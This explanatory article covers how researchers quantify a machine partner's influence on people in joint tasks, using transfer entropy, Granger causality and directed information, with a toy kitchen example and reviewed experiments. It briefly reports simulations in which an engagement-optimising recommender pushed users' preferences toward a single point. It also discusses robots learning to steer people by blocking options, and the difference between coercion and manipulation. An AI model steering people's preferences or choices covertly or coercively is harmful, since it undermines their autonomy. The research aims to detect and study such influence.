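# Measuring how AI systems influence human behaviour in joint human-machine tasks

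## Influence in a joint task, and the quantities used to measure it

When a person shares a task with a robot, a virtual character or an AI agent, the machine's behaviour changes what the person does, whether or not anyone designed it to. Roboticists, psychologists and AI safety researchers have tried to measure that change using information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, and the statistics of cause and effect. A very small example shows most of what can go right or wrong with these tools.

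A person and a robot share a kitchen with two pots, a left one and a right one. At each step the robot moves to a pot, the person sees where it went, and then the person picks a pot too. The person prefers the left pot, which stands nearer the ingredients, but dislikes crowding. Suppose the probabilities are these:

| Robot | Person picks left | Person picks right |
|---|---|---|
| goes left | 0.1 | 0.9 |
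| goes right | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| absent | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The robot is the person's *partner*, a term that also covers virtual characters and AI agents. *Joint action* (Sebanz, Bekkering and Knoblich, 2006) gave a working definition of joint action that psychologists still use: a social interaction in which two or more individuals coordinate their actions in space and time to change something in their environment. A *joint task* is a joint action in which one of the participants is a machine.

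The table is the person's *policy*. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that a person or machine uses to pick an action in each situation. Computer scientists usually write the joint task as a two-player Markov game. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with a set of states (here, what is in each pot), a set of actions for each player, a function that gives the next state from the current state and both actions, and a reward that cooperating players share. The policies in the paper assign one action to each state. For people, it is safer to let a policy assign a probability to each action, because the same cook in the same situation does not always do the same thing.

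### Influence is a comparison

Suppose the robot has gone right, and the person now picks left with probability 0.9. The robot's measured influence depends on the alternative used for comparison. If the robot had gone left, the person would have picked left with probability 0.1, a difference of 0.8. If the robot had followed a policy of choosing its pot by coin toss, the probability would have been 0.5, a difference of 0.4. If the person had been alone in the kitchen, the probability would still have been 0.9, so the difference is zero.

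All of these answers are correct. *Influence* is the difference that the partner's behaviour makes to the person's behaviour, compared with a stated alternative. Without that alternative, a figure for influence has no definite meaning. The statistician Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, made the general point that "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause." He wrote the effect of a treatment t on a unit u as Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u), the response under t minus the response the same unit would have given under the control condition c. Definitions in ordinary language tend to leave the second term vague. Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute, counts as influence whatever leads a person to do, believe or feel something they would not otherwise have done, believed or felt, where "otherwise"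 stands for an unspecified alternative.

Researchers have measured influence against different baselines. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) compared an agent's action with others it could have taken. Their artificial agents simulate these alternatives and compute how each would have changed the other agent's action probabilities. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared whole policies, reasoning that choosing a recommendation algorithm also means choosing how to influence its users. In *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation*, Li, Isele and colleagues (2023) trained one predictor on simulated traffic without their self-driving vehicle. They measured the vehicle's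 influence on each nearby driver by how much the predictions with and without it differed.

These alternatives are not always interchangeable, though two of the papers come close to treating them as if they were. Carroll and colleagues use a recommender that picks at random to approximate having no recommender. Jaques and colleagues average the other agent's policy over the moves the influencer might have made, and describe the result as the policy that agent would follow if it did not consider the influencer. Neither method can substitute for absence in the kitchen, because a robot that picks at random still stands in front of a pot. With that robot, the person chooses left half the time, compared with nine times in ten when alone. Whether a random partner can substitute for an absent one depends on whether the partner's presence limits what the person can do.

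### Agreement, coordination and good results

In a second version of the kitchen, a screen hides the robot and the person from each other, and at each step a lamp lights up over one of the pots. Each of them independently goes to the lit pot nine times in ten. They will pick the same pot on 82% of steps (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), even though the robot's actions have no effect on the person. Agreement is how often two choices match, while influence depends on what one choice would have been had the other differed. In the original kitchen, the two pick different pots nine times in ten because the person is reacting to the robot.

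Shared signals of this sort are common. Sebanz and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who sees a red traffic light and can predict that the cars will stop without watching any particular car.

Coordination can also occur without influence. Suppose the person always works the left pot and the robot always works the right one. They never collide, and the person would carry on as before if the robot broke down or wandered to the left. Jaques and colleagues call influence "arguably necessary for coordination", and give the example of two agents manipulating an object together. That seems right for carrying a table, where each carrier has to correct for the other's stumbles, but it seems wrong for anything that a convention or a clock can settle in advance. Whoever set up the convention may have influenced both parties, but that is a comparison between arrangements rather than between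 moves.

Good team results measure influence even less directly. If the robot cooks in the right pot while the person cooks in the left one exactly as they would have alone, output doubles but the person's behaviour does not change. *Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration* (Freedman and Williams, 2020) defines a robot's helpfulness as the cost of the task for the human alone minus its cost for the team. In the paper's example, a person needs nine steps to bake a blueberry pie and the pair needs six, so helpfulness is three steps, or a third of the person's original nine. This measure also uses "no partner" as its baseline, but it compares only costs, not the person's choices.

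Biswas and colleagues tested how closely a team's results track its cooperation. They recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot, to play a version of the cooking game Overcooked with artificial agents that other groups had trained to cooperate with strangers. They counted constructive interdependencies, cases in which one player's action creates a condition that the other player's later action needs, and both actions help get a soup served. For example, one cook leaves an onion on the counter and the other puts it in the pot. The count correlated strongly with reward (r = 0.81) in a kitchen where neither player could finish alone, but only weakly (r = 0.19) in a kitchen where each could. With human partners, an agent called COLE earned an average reward of 57 in the first kitchen, with 11.4 constructive interdependencies per game, and 76 in the second, with about 1.9. People did try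 to start hand-overs in the second kitchen, where cooperation was optional, but the agents failed to take up between 70% and 98% of them.

A high score is poor evidence that the players were responding to each other. A count of hand-overs does not measure influence either, because it comes from a single record of play and cannot show what would have happened without them. A cook who picked up an onion from the counter might otherwise have fetched one from the dispenser a moment later.

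### What the number is for

One reason to measure influence is to build better partners. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe a person who starts chopping tomatoes because they are close by, when the team would do better if the person plated the main course and left the salad to the robot. The robot could put a plate next to the person or block the way to the tomatoes. The paper's method learns such strategies from recordings of people playing with each other, even if nobody in the recordings tried them. It also aims at lasting effects. For example, if the robot keeps a person away from an ingredient for long enough, the person may go on avoiding it after the way is clear.

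The other reason is to catch pressure that nobody intended. People exert such pressure on each other all the time. Sebanz and colleagues report a study in which pairs sat side by side in rocking chairs and were told to rock at their own preferred pace. When they looked at each other, they fell into the same rhythm, even in chairs with different natural frequencies. Machines can do something similar, with more at stake. In simulations by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. A recommender that optimised only for the next choice did the same to a lesser degree. Carroll and colleagues want designers to estimate such shifts before deployment.

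The size of an influence does not show whether it is welcome. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that Jaques and colleagues reward an agent for its effect on others whether or not anyone benefits. The plate and the blocked tomatoes might shift the cook's choices by the same amount, though only the blocking looks like coercion (steering someone by removing or penalising their other options). Manipulation (steering someone covertly or by bypassing their judgement) may cause a large shift even while leaving every option open.

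### Four quantities in bits

With only two pots to choose from, a difference of probabilities is enough to measure influence. For many possible actions, or continuous movements, researchers mostly use quantities based on those in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948). Below, X is the person's choice and Y is the robot's.

*Entropy* is the average uncertainty about a variable:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

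The base-2 logarithm gives the result in bits. A person who picks each pot with probability 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit. A person who picks one pot with probability 0.9 has an entropy of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits, and a person who always picks the same pot has an entropy of 0.

*Mutual information* is how many bits knowing one variable removes, on average, from the uncertainty about another:

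I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the entropy of X that remains once Y is known, averaged over the values of Y. Suppose the robot in the original kitchen chooses its pot by tossing a coin. For an observer who cannot see the robot, the person's choice is also a coin toss, with an entropy of 1 bit. For an observer who can see the robot, the entropy is 0.469 bits. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

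Mutual information needs careful interpretation for three reasons. First, it is symmetric. The person's choice carries as much information about the robot's as the robot's does about the person's, so the measure cannot be used to distinguish leader from follower. Second, it depends on how much the robot varies. If the robot always goes right, Y has no uncertainty and the mutual information is zero, even though the person would still have moved away had the robot gone left. Third, a shared cause can make it positive without any influence. In the kitchen with the screen and the lamp, knowing the robot's pot lets an observer guess the person's with 82% accuracy, which leaves 0.680 bits of uncertainty out of 1. The mutual information is therefore 0.320 bits, although neither choice influences the other.

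*Conditional mutual information* repeats the calculation with a third variable Z already known:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

Let Z be the lamp. An observer who knows which lamp is lit has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the person's choice, and still has 0.469 after also seeing the robot's, so the conditional mutual information is zero, as it should be. This calculation requires a record of which lamp was lit. Conditioning can also raise the mutual information. Suppose the robot again chooses by coin toss, and the person always joins it when the soup is heavy and always avoids it when the soup is light, with each kind of soup on half the steps. An observer who doesn't know which soup it is learns nothing about the person's choice from the robot's, so the mutual information is 0. Once the observer knows the soup, they can work out the person's choice exactly from the robot's, and the conditional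 mutual information is 1 bit.

Transfer entropy, the most common measure for recorded interactions, is the conditional mutual information between the robot's past actions and the person's next action, given the person's own past actions. *Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) computes it as the entropy of an agent's next action without the other agent's past actions taken into account, minus the entropy with them taken into account.

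*Kullback-Leibler divergence* compares two probability distributions over the same actions, p and q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

The divergence is zero when p and q are identical and grows as p gives more probability to actions that q makes unlikely. This suits influence well, since p can be the person's policy given what the robot did and q the policy under the alternative. For the robot that went right, p is (0.9, 0.1). Against the coin-tossing robot, q is (0.5, 0.5), and the divergence is 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322 = 0.531 bits. Against the robot that went left, q is (0.1, 0.9) and the divergence is 2.54 bits. Against the empty kitchen, q equals p and the divergence is 0. The order matters, since exchanging p and q in the coin-toss comparison gives 0.737 bits. If q assigns zero probability to an action that has positive probability under p, the divergence is infinite.

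The value 0.531 appears twice because mutual information is the average, over all the robot's moves, of the divergence between the person's policy given the robot's move and the person's overall policy. Jaques and colleagues use this divergence as their influence reward, and prove that in expectation it rewards mutual information between the agents' actions, given the state.

### Where the evidence comes from

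The robot in the kitchen can't go both left and right at the same step, so nobody can observe both responses, Yₜ(u) and Y꜀(u), on the same unit. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Every method of measuring influence therefore has to infer the missing response.

Some studies measure influence from recordings. In *Identifying Influential Actions in Human-Robot Interactions*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) logged the velocity of a remotely controlled robot and its distance from the person during conversations. They call a robot action influential if it reduces uncertainty about what follows. Recordings are easy to collect and keep the interaction natural. But this definition is based on prediction, so in Holland's terms it establishes association, not causation. The robot behind the screen would meet it in any recording that left out the lamp.

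Other measures rely on intervention. An experimenter sets the partner's action from outside, for instance by coin toss, so that no common cause can determine both parties' actions. Comparing many steps or many people then gives an average effect, though not the effect on any one person. Gausen argues for randomised trials of this kind because influence depends on who the user is, how long the interaction lasts and where it takes place, none of which can be seen from a model's outputs alone.

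A third source is a person's decision before and after advice. The person chooses a pot, hears the robot's recommendation, and chooses again. The first choice stands in for what the person would have done without the robot. According to Holland, a before-and-after comparison on one unit assumes that the response does not depend on when it is measured and that the earlier measurement does not affect the later one. The first assumption fails if the cook would have changed their mind anyway, and the second fails if the cook sticks to the left pot to stay consistent.

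## Transfer entropy and directed information

Mutual information has no direction, and a shared routine is enough to make it positive. A simple fix is to shift one of the recordings by a step and measure how many bits the robot's last choice gives about the person's next one. Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, considered this only a partial fix. If the person and the robot both switch pots at every step out of habit, the robot's last choice identifies the person's next choice exactly, so the shifted mutual information is 1 bit. But the person's own last choice identifies it just as well, so the robot's record adds nothing. In one of Schreiber's simulations, a chain of coupled units settled into a two-step cycle, and their mutual information was also 1 bit although no new information was passing between them.

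Schreiber's alternative, transfer entropy, counts only what the partner's past adds to the person's own past.

### The definition, term by term

Let X be the person's choices and Y the robot's. The transfer entropy from robot to person is a difference between two conditional entropies:

T(Y→X) = H(X′ | X⁻) − H(X′ | X⁻, Y⁻)

X′ is the person's next action, X⁻ is the person's last k actions, and Y⁻ is the partner's last l actions. The first entropy is an observer's uncertainty about the person's next action after watching only the person, and the second is the uncertainty after watching both the person and the partner. The difference, in bits per step, is how much the partner's past improves prediction of the person's next action once the person's own past is known.

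In a variant of the kitchen example, the person and the robot choose at the same moment, so the person can react only to the robot's previous choice. The robot tosses a coin at each step, and the person copies the robot's previous choice 90% of the time. An observer who sees only the person's past choices has 1 bit of uncertainty about the next one, the same as for a coin toss. An observer who also sees the robot's previous choice has 0.469 bits. The transfer entropy from the robot to the person is the difference, 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits per step.

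If the person copies only 70% of the time, the second entropy rises to 0.881 bits and the transfer entropy falls to 0.119 bits. The transfer entropy in the reverse direction is zero in both cases, because the person's past actions don't help predict a coin toss.

When the person's copying rate falls from 40 to 20 percentage points above the 50% expected by chance, transfer entropy falls by more than three quarters, from 0.531 to 0.119 bits. Schreiber derived the same pattern for weakly coupled units, where transfer entropy grows with the square of the coupling strength. A weak influence therefore produces very few bits of transfer entropy, which are hard to distinguish from estimation error.

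Transfer entropy also has an upper limit, which it reaches when the source's past completely determines the target's next state, as *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) explains. The second entropy is then zero, so the transfer entropy equals the first entropy, which is the person's unpredictability given their own past. If a person has a rigid routine, the transfer entropy from any partner to them must therefore be low.

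Conditioning on the person's past can raise the measured information as well as lower it, as with the heavy and light soup. If the person stays at the same pot whenever the robot has just gone left and switches whenever it has just gone right, the shifted mutual information is zero but the transfer entropy is 1 bit.

Schreiber also tried the measure on a recording of a sleeping patient with sleep apnoea. The shifted mutual information between heart rate and breathing rate was almost the same in both directions, but the transfer entropy was larger from heart to breath than from breath to heart over a wide range of resolutions. He added that both signals could be responding to a common trigger. If the trigger is known, an analyst can also condition both entropies on it, as with the lamp in the screened kitchen.

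### Choosing the history lengths and the lag

The result depends on how much of each history the analyst includes. For the partner's history, Schreiber suggested either l = k or l = 1, and usually preferred l = 1 because it needs less computation.

If the person's history is too short, transfer entropy can be positive even when the robot has no influence. Suppose the person ignores the robot and, nine times in ten, returns to the pot they used two steps earlier, while the robot always copies the person's last choice. With k = 1, the person's latest choice doesn't help predict the next one, so the entropy given the person's history alone is 1 bit. Adding the robot's latest choice reduces this to 0.469 bits, because it is a copy of the earlier choice that the person tends to repeat. The transfer entropy from robot to person is therefore 0.531 bits, the same as for a person who really does copy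 the robot. With k = 2, the person's history already includes the earlier choice, so the transfer entropy is zero.

Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya (2008) describe this problem in general terms in *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems*. When source and target influence each other, information from the target's own past can return to it through the source and look like an independent flow. Conditioning on the target's history removes this effect, but only as far back as the history goes, so they conclude that the history length k should in principle be infinite, which no real recording allows. Even in the kitchen, five steps of history for each party make 1,024 combinations, and a short recording will contain few examples of each.

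The partner's history has to reach back at least as far as the delay in the person's response. If a robot chooses by coin toss and the person copies its choice from two steps ago, the robot's latest choice doesn't help predict the person's next one, so the transfer entropy with l = 1 is zero. Setting l = 2 recovers the 0.531 bits, as does keeping l = 1 and adding a lag that moves the one-step window back to the choice the person copies. For physical movement, the right delay depends on reaction time. *Social Cue Detection and Analysis Using Transfer Entropy* (Jiang, Croft and Burke, 2023) matches its history length to estimates of human response time, and cites a range of roughly 0.18 to 0.9 seconds for reactions to visual cues.

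Even with suitable histories, transfer entropy depends on the partner's habits as well as the person's. Suppose the person still copies the robot 90% of the time, but the robot now repeats its own last choice 90% of the time instead of tossing a coin. The person's last choice is then a fair clue to the robot's, and with k = l = 1 the transfer entropy drops from 0.531 to 0.333 bits, even though the person's policy hasn't changed.

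### Net transfer entropy

Researchers who want to know which party leads often subtract one direction from the other:

net transfer = T(Y→X) − T(X→Y)

For the coin-tossing robot and the person who copies it, the net transfer entropy from robot to person is 0.531 − 0 = 0.531 bits. If the robot also copies the person, so that each repeats the other's last choice nine times in ten, the transfer entropy with one step of history is 0.531 bits in each direction and the net is zero. The net is also zero for two cooks who toss coins and ignore each other. The sum of the two directions distinguishes these two cases, since it is 1.062 bits when the robot and person copy each other and zero for the two cooks.

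In *Tilting Together*, Trendafilov, Schmitz and colleagues (2020) computed this sum and difference for pairs of people who steered a virtual ball around a track by tilting a tablet, each controlling one axis. On a circular track, the sum rose over the first few one-minute trials and levelled off at about 0.25 bits. In some pairs the difference kept the same sign, which Trendafilov and colleagues interpreted as one person leading and the other following. Pairs with a difference near zero tracked the ball well in some trials and badly in others. In the circular task, the sign of the difference correlated only modestly (0.34) with the players' own accounts of who had led.

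### Scoring single moments

Transfer entropy is an average over a whole recording, so it doesn't show when the influence took place. Lizier and colleagues pointed out that the average is made of scores for single steps, which they call *local transfer entropy*:

t = log₂ [ p(x′ | x⁻, y⁻) / p(x′ | x⁻) ]

The small letters stand for what actually happened at that step. The score compares the probability of the person's action given both histories with its probability given only the person's own. When the person copies the coin-tossing robot, the score is log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.848 bits. When the person does the opposite, it is log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.322 bits. The average, weighted by how often each case occurs, is 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322 = 0.531 bits, as before.

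A negative score means that the partner's past made the actual action look less likely than it otherwise would have. Lizier and colleagues call the source misleading at such a step. This can happen by chance or because something else is acting on the target. A negative score doesn't mean that the partner had negative influence or no influence. A person who saw the robot go left and deliberately went right, against their usual habit, would also produce one.

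Lizier and colleagues tested local transfer entropy on cellular automata, rows of cells that repeatedly update their states by a fixed rule. Researchers had long suspected that small patterns travelling across the row carry most of the information from one region to another. Local transfer entropy was high at these patterns, which a single average for the whole system could not have located.

Jiang, Croft and Burke applied a related idea to people. They trained neural networks to predict a person's movement with and without the other person's recent movement, and computed the entropy of both predictions at every moment. They counted a moment as a social cue when including the other person's movement reduced the entropy, and the reduction was more than three moving standard deviations above its moving average. Their score isn't quite the local transfer entropy of Lizier and colleagues, because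 it depends on how certain the two predictions were and not on what the person then did. In the kitchen example, it would be 0.531 at every step, whether or not the person copied the robot. Their method singles out moments when the partner's movement became unusually useful for prediction, which is a sensible definition of a cue.

Their score can also be negative, which they attribute to using continuous data. But true transfer entropy can't be negative on average, even for continuous data. A negative score can arise at a particular moment because the partner's movement leaves an observer less certain than before, or because the two networks are fitted separately and one fits better than the other.

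### Granger causality

For continuous quantities such as walking speed, an older statistical method is much easier to compute. The mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed the idea, and the economist Clive Granger turned it into a procedure using linear regression. An analyst first predicts the person's speed from the person's own recent speeds and notes the variance of the errors, V₁. The analyst then adds the robot's recent speeds to the regression and notes the new error variance, V₂. *Granger causality* from robot to person is the natural logarithm of the ratio:

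F(Y→X) = ln(V₁/V₂)

If the robot's past does not improve the prediction, the error variances are equal and F is zero. If it halves the error variance, F is ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

The resemblance to transfer entropy is plain, and Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, worked out the exact relation. A variable is Gaussian if it follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, and its entropy then depends only on its variance V:

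H = ½ log₂(2πeV)

Subtracting one such entropy from another cancels the constants, so the transfer entropy is ½ log₂(V₁/V₂). *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) also uses this form for one step of history. When both are measured with natural logarithms, Granger causality is exactly twice the transfer entropy. If the robot's past halves the error variance, the transfer entropy is half a bit per step. If it reduces the variance by a tenth, the transfer entropy is 0.076 bits. When the person's movement has several dimensions, Barnett and colleagues replace the variance with the determinant of the errors' covariance matrix, and the result still holds.

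The equivalence between Granger causality and transfer entropy requires all the variables to be jointly Gaussian. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) notes that nonlinear versions of Granger causality detect nothing extra in such data. When the variables aren't jointly Gaussian, the two measures can disagree completely. For example, if a person stays put when the robot goes left and switches when it goes right, a linear regression with a separate term for each party's last position finds no pattern. The Granger causality, F, is therefore zero, while the transfer entropy is 1 bit. Errors in the other direction are less of a worry, since Barnett and colleagues cite a proof that nonzero Granger causality implies nonzero transfer entropy in general.

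*Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* (2021), a set of online notes, presents the information-theoretic version as what Granger should have meant, and says the linear definition "confused the idea with what you could practically calculate in the 1960s." That may be right about the concept, but ease of calculation still matters a lot when analysing an hour of motion data. Statisticians know how Granger causality behaves in large samples when there is no real link, so testing it for significance is routine. Barnett and colleagues knew of no comparable general result for transfer entropy, and warned that simple ways of estimating it, such as sorting continuous values into bins, often fail to converge on the correct answer.

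### Directed information

Transfer entropy gives a rate per step from a fixed amount of history. *Directed information* is a total for a whole interaction, with histories that grow as the interaction goes on. Communication theorist James Massey defined it in 1990, adapting a measure that Hans Marko had published in 1973. From robot to person over n steps, it is

I(Yⁿ → Xⁿ) = Σ I(Yⁱ ; Xᵢ | Xⁱ⁻¹), summed over i = 1 to n

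Here Yⁱ is the robot's actions up to and including step i, Xᵢ is the person's action at step i, and Xⁱ⁻¹ is the person's actions before step i. Each term measures how much information the robot's past and present actions give about the person's current action, once the person's own past is known. No term includes the robot's future actions. Ordinary mutual information between the two complete records does include them, so when the robot reacts to the person, it also counts the person's influence on the robot.

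Mutual information can be high even when a robot has no influence on a person. Suppose the person tosses a coin to make each choice and ignores the robot, which always copies the person's last choice. Over 100 steps, the two records share 99 bits of mutual information, but the directed information from robot to person is zero. The same problem arises in communication channels whose output feeds back to the sender. *Finite State Channels with Time-Invariant Deterministic Feedback* explains that mutual information then includes a part due to the feedback and not to the channel itself.

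A conservation law says where the 99 bits belong. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, state it in a form that they adapt from a 2005 paper by Massey and Massey:

I(Xⁿ ; Yⁿ) = I(Yⁿ → Xⁿ) + I(Xⁿ⁻¹ → Yⁿ)

The last term is the directed information from person to robot, counting only what the person did before each of the robot's actions. Without this one-step delay, both directions would include the information shared within a step. Neither direction's information can be negative, so each is at most the total and equals it only if the other is zero. For the shadowing robot, all 99 bits run from person to robot.

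The law is most useful when both parties adapt. In the earlier example, two cooks each copy the other's last choice nine times in ten, starting from independent coin tosses. Over 100 steps their records share 42.4 bits, 21.2 in each direction. After the first reaction, that is 0.211 bits per step in each direction, well below the 0.531 that transfer entropy gave with one step of history. The figure is lower because it takes a longer history into account. The robot's last move was probably a copy of what the person did one step before it, so the person's own record already predicts much of what the robot passes back.

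Tsur and Permuter (2024) show in *InfoMat* that directed information, when it leaves out the present step, is a sum of transfer entropies with growing histories. They also use a three-part version of the conservation law: the delayed information from robot to person, the delayed information from person to robot, and the information that the two actions share within each step, given everything before it.

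Whether to keep that third part separate depends on the order of moves. In the original kitchen, the robot moves first and the person sees it before choosing, so Massey's formula correctly counts the information shared within a step in the robot-to-person direction. In the kitchen with the screen and the lamp, neither party can see the other. If the lamp lights a random pot at each step, both transfer entropies are zero, but the two actions share 0.320 bits within every step. Massey's formula would assign all of this to the robot's influence on the person or, with the parties swapped, to the person's influence on the robot. The three-part version leaves it unassigned, which is correct here because neither party influences the other. Leaving it unassigned can be wrong for recorded movement. If a system records positions once a second and the person responds in a third of a second, the response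 can fall within the same sample as the movement that caused it.

An entry in the Encyclopedia of Computational Neuroscience suggests using directed information to look for causes. If one process causes changes in another, the directed information should be large in that direction, and one may also require it to be small in the reverse direction. The entry warns that inferring causes from observations alone is an ill-posed problem. The requirement about the reverse direction suits a one-way signal but is a poor fit for joint tasks. It would reject the two cooks who copy each other, even though each responds to the other at every step.

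## Experiments that measured information transfer from a machine partner to a person

The kitchen examples came with exact probabilities, so finding the transfer entropy took only arithmetic. Researchers who study real people have to estimate the probabilities from a few minutes of each person's movement. They also have to decide what to record, how finely to sample it and what to compare the result with.

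### A partner that leads or follows

Nakayama, Ruiz Marín and colleagues (2017), in *Plasticity in leader–follower roles in human teams*, set up a stand by the Gowanus Canal, a badly polluted waterway in Brooklyn, and asked 40 passers-by to help catalogue photographs of it. For up to five minutes, each volunteer steered a boat along an on-screen map of the canal, which had 20 stops. At a stop, they could either tag a photograph by labelling the objects in it or validate tags their partner had left there. Neither partner could validate their own tags, so a stop counted towards the team's total only if one tagged a photograph and the other later checked it. The volunteers believed their partner was another person at a remote location, but it was a computer program.

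The program had two versions, leading and following. When both kinds of work were available, the leading version chose to tag with probability 0.7 and the following version with probability 0.1. Nakayama and colleagues randomly paired 22 people with the leading version and 18 with the following version. Both versions chose their destinations based on the state of the stops and did not react to how the person's boat was moving.

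The analysis coded each boat as moving left, moving right or staying still 60 times a second. It then grouped these codes into threes, with a fixed time gap between one code and the next, and computed transfer entropy from the 27 possible patterns. The average transfer from program to person was 0.015 bits with the leading version and 0.011 bits with the following one (p = 0.042). The average transfer from person to program did not differ significantly between the leading version (0.012 bits) and the following one (0.010 bits). The net transfer from program to person was significantly above zero with the leading version (0.0026 bits, p = 0.026) but not with the following one (0.001 bits, p = 0.107).

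People also adapted their choice of work. Nakayama and colleagues scored this from −1, for a person who always follows the partner to a stop, to 1, for a person whom the partner always follows. The average was −0.196 with the leading version, clearly below zero, and 0.172 with the following version, a difference from zero that could be chance. The versions differed less than planned because the following version kept running out of tags to check and had to create its own, so it validated 44% of the time instead of the planned 90%.

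Random pairing makes this better evidence than most recordings, since the difference between the groups must come from the program or from chance. It is less clear what the difference means, because transfer entropy depends on the partner's habits as well as the person's, as with the robot that kept repeating its own last choice. The leading version spent more of its time heading for untagged stops, so its boat probably moved in different patterns. That could raise the estimate even if people watched both versions equally closely.

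As a null check, Nakayama and colleagues simulated 1,000 sessions in which the two versions worked with each other. The average net transfer was −0.001 bits, a difference from zero well within what chance would produce. This addresses the concern that having one party tag and the other validate would produce a lead and a lag in their movements even if neither responded to the other's boat.

But the check covers only the net figure, and the subtraction cancels any error that inflates both directions equally. The estimates from person to program suggest that there was some error of this kind. The leading version of the program did not react to the movement of the person's boat, yet the estimated transfer from person to program was 0.012 bits, four-fifths of the estimate from program to person. Part of this may be real, because the program changed course when the person reached its target stop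 first, but the rest is probably estimation error.

The choice of time gap is a bigger problem. Nakayama and colleagues tried every gap from 2 to 60 frames and kept the one that gave the strongest effect for each group. The chosen gaps, 0.18 and 0.17 seconds, are reassuringly plausible as reaction times, but picking the best of 59 gaps makes a chance result more likely to look significant, and the reported p-values were already close to 0.05. Net transfer with the leading version also varied a lot between people, with a standard deviation twice the average. Going by the reported averages and standard deviations, net transfer didn't differ significantly between the two groups, although it differed significantly from zero in only one of them.

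Pairs completed fewer stops with the leading version (9.1) than with the following version (12.4). People worked about equally hard in both groups, visiting 13.9 and 13.4 stops, but the leading version often did not validate their tags. Net transfer did not predict how many stops a pair completed (p = 0.497), but the choice of work did. People who led more completed more stops with the following version and fewer with the leading one. This makes sense because the score depended on who tagged and who validated, and the boats could move independently without hurting the team.

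### A teacher that stops adjusting

The canal program ignored the person's movements throughout. In *The Virtual Teacher (VT) Paradigm*, Kostrubiec, Dumas and colleagues (2015) used a partner whose responses to the learner they could switch off halfway through a trial. The partner was an animated finger on a screen, and the learner watched it while swinging an index finger from side to side about once a second. People can easily move in step with another finger or exactly opposite to it, but find it hard to hold a pattern in between, such as a quarter of a cycle (90°) apart.

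Equations of motion drove the animated finger, which acted as the teacher. The coupling terms in these equations used the learner's position and speed to shift the teacher's timing and bring the pair towards a chosen pattern. These terms let the learner influence the teacher, so the learner could still respond to what was on the screen when they were switched off. In each trial, the teacher adjusted for 20 seconds. Kostrubiec and colleagues then removed some or all of the coupling for about 10 seconds while the learner tried to keep the pattern going.

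In the first experiment, six people practised 13 patterns. The second part of each trial removed the main coupling term but kept another that pulled the teacher towards moving in step. Transfer entropy then rose in both directions, with no difference between them. In the second experiment, eight people practised the 90° pattern, and all the coupling was switched off so that the teacher ran like a metronome. Transfer from teacher to learner rose, but transfer from learner to teacher did not. During the metronome period, transfer was higher from teacher to learner than in the other direction (p < 0.01).

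Kostrubiec and colleagues think more information flowed from the machine teacher once it stopped responding mainly because the rhythm became less stable. While the teacher was adjusting, the pair kept a steady rhythm, so each finger's own past already predicted its next position and the other finger's past added little. When the adjusting stopped, the rhythm became irregular, so the partner's past could reduce more uncertainty. This explanation follows from the upper limit on transfer entropy and fits both experiments. The researchers also point out that the measure counts only the teacher's past positions. They suggest that learners relied on the teacher's current position while it was adjusting and on its past positions afterwards, but the experiments did not test this possibility separately.

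Another explanation follows from the definition of information transfer. A teacher that adjusts to the learner partly repeats what the learner has just done, as with the two cooks who copied each other, and this repetition adds little to a prediction of the learner's next action from the learner's own past. Because a metronome repeats nothing from the learner, its past can add more to the prediction, even if the learner pays no more attention to it than to the teacher.

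The length of the recordings may also explain some of the rise. Short recordings often inflate estimates of transfer entropy, and Kostrubiec and colleagues compared 20 seconds of adjustment with 10 seconds of metronome. In the first experiment, they split the second part of the trial into two five-second halves, each with only about five finger swings. Length can't explain why transfer was higher in the first half than in the second, since the halves are equally long. It is also unlikely to explain the gap between the two directions of transfer in the second experiment, since both were estimated from the same seconds of movement.

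The pair performed worse when the transfer was higher. In the second experiment, the two fingers were about 81° apart on average while the teacher was adjusting, close to the target of 90°. This fell to about 32° in the metronome period, when only the learner was holding the pattern. The learners' average error in that period fell from 55° in the first block of practice to 42° in the last, but much of the pair's earlier accuracy must have come from the teacher moving itself into position. The good performance was therefore largely a sign of the learner's effect on the teacher rather than the teacher's effect on the learner.

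*Digital screener of socio-motor agency balancing motor autonomy and motor control* (Bermperidis, Rai and Torres, 2024), a study of children undergoing autism assessments, complicates the explanation based on stability. The children's partner was a human clinician, although the paper also discusses protecting people from control by AI agents. The researchers put motion sensors on the wrists and torsos of each child and the clinician, and analysed 26 children aged 4 to 15. They reduced the movements to sequences of active and quiet moments, and estimated transfer entropy in windows of about eight seconds with a history of 20 steps.

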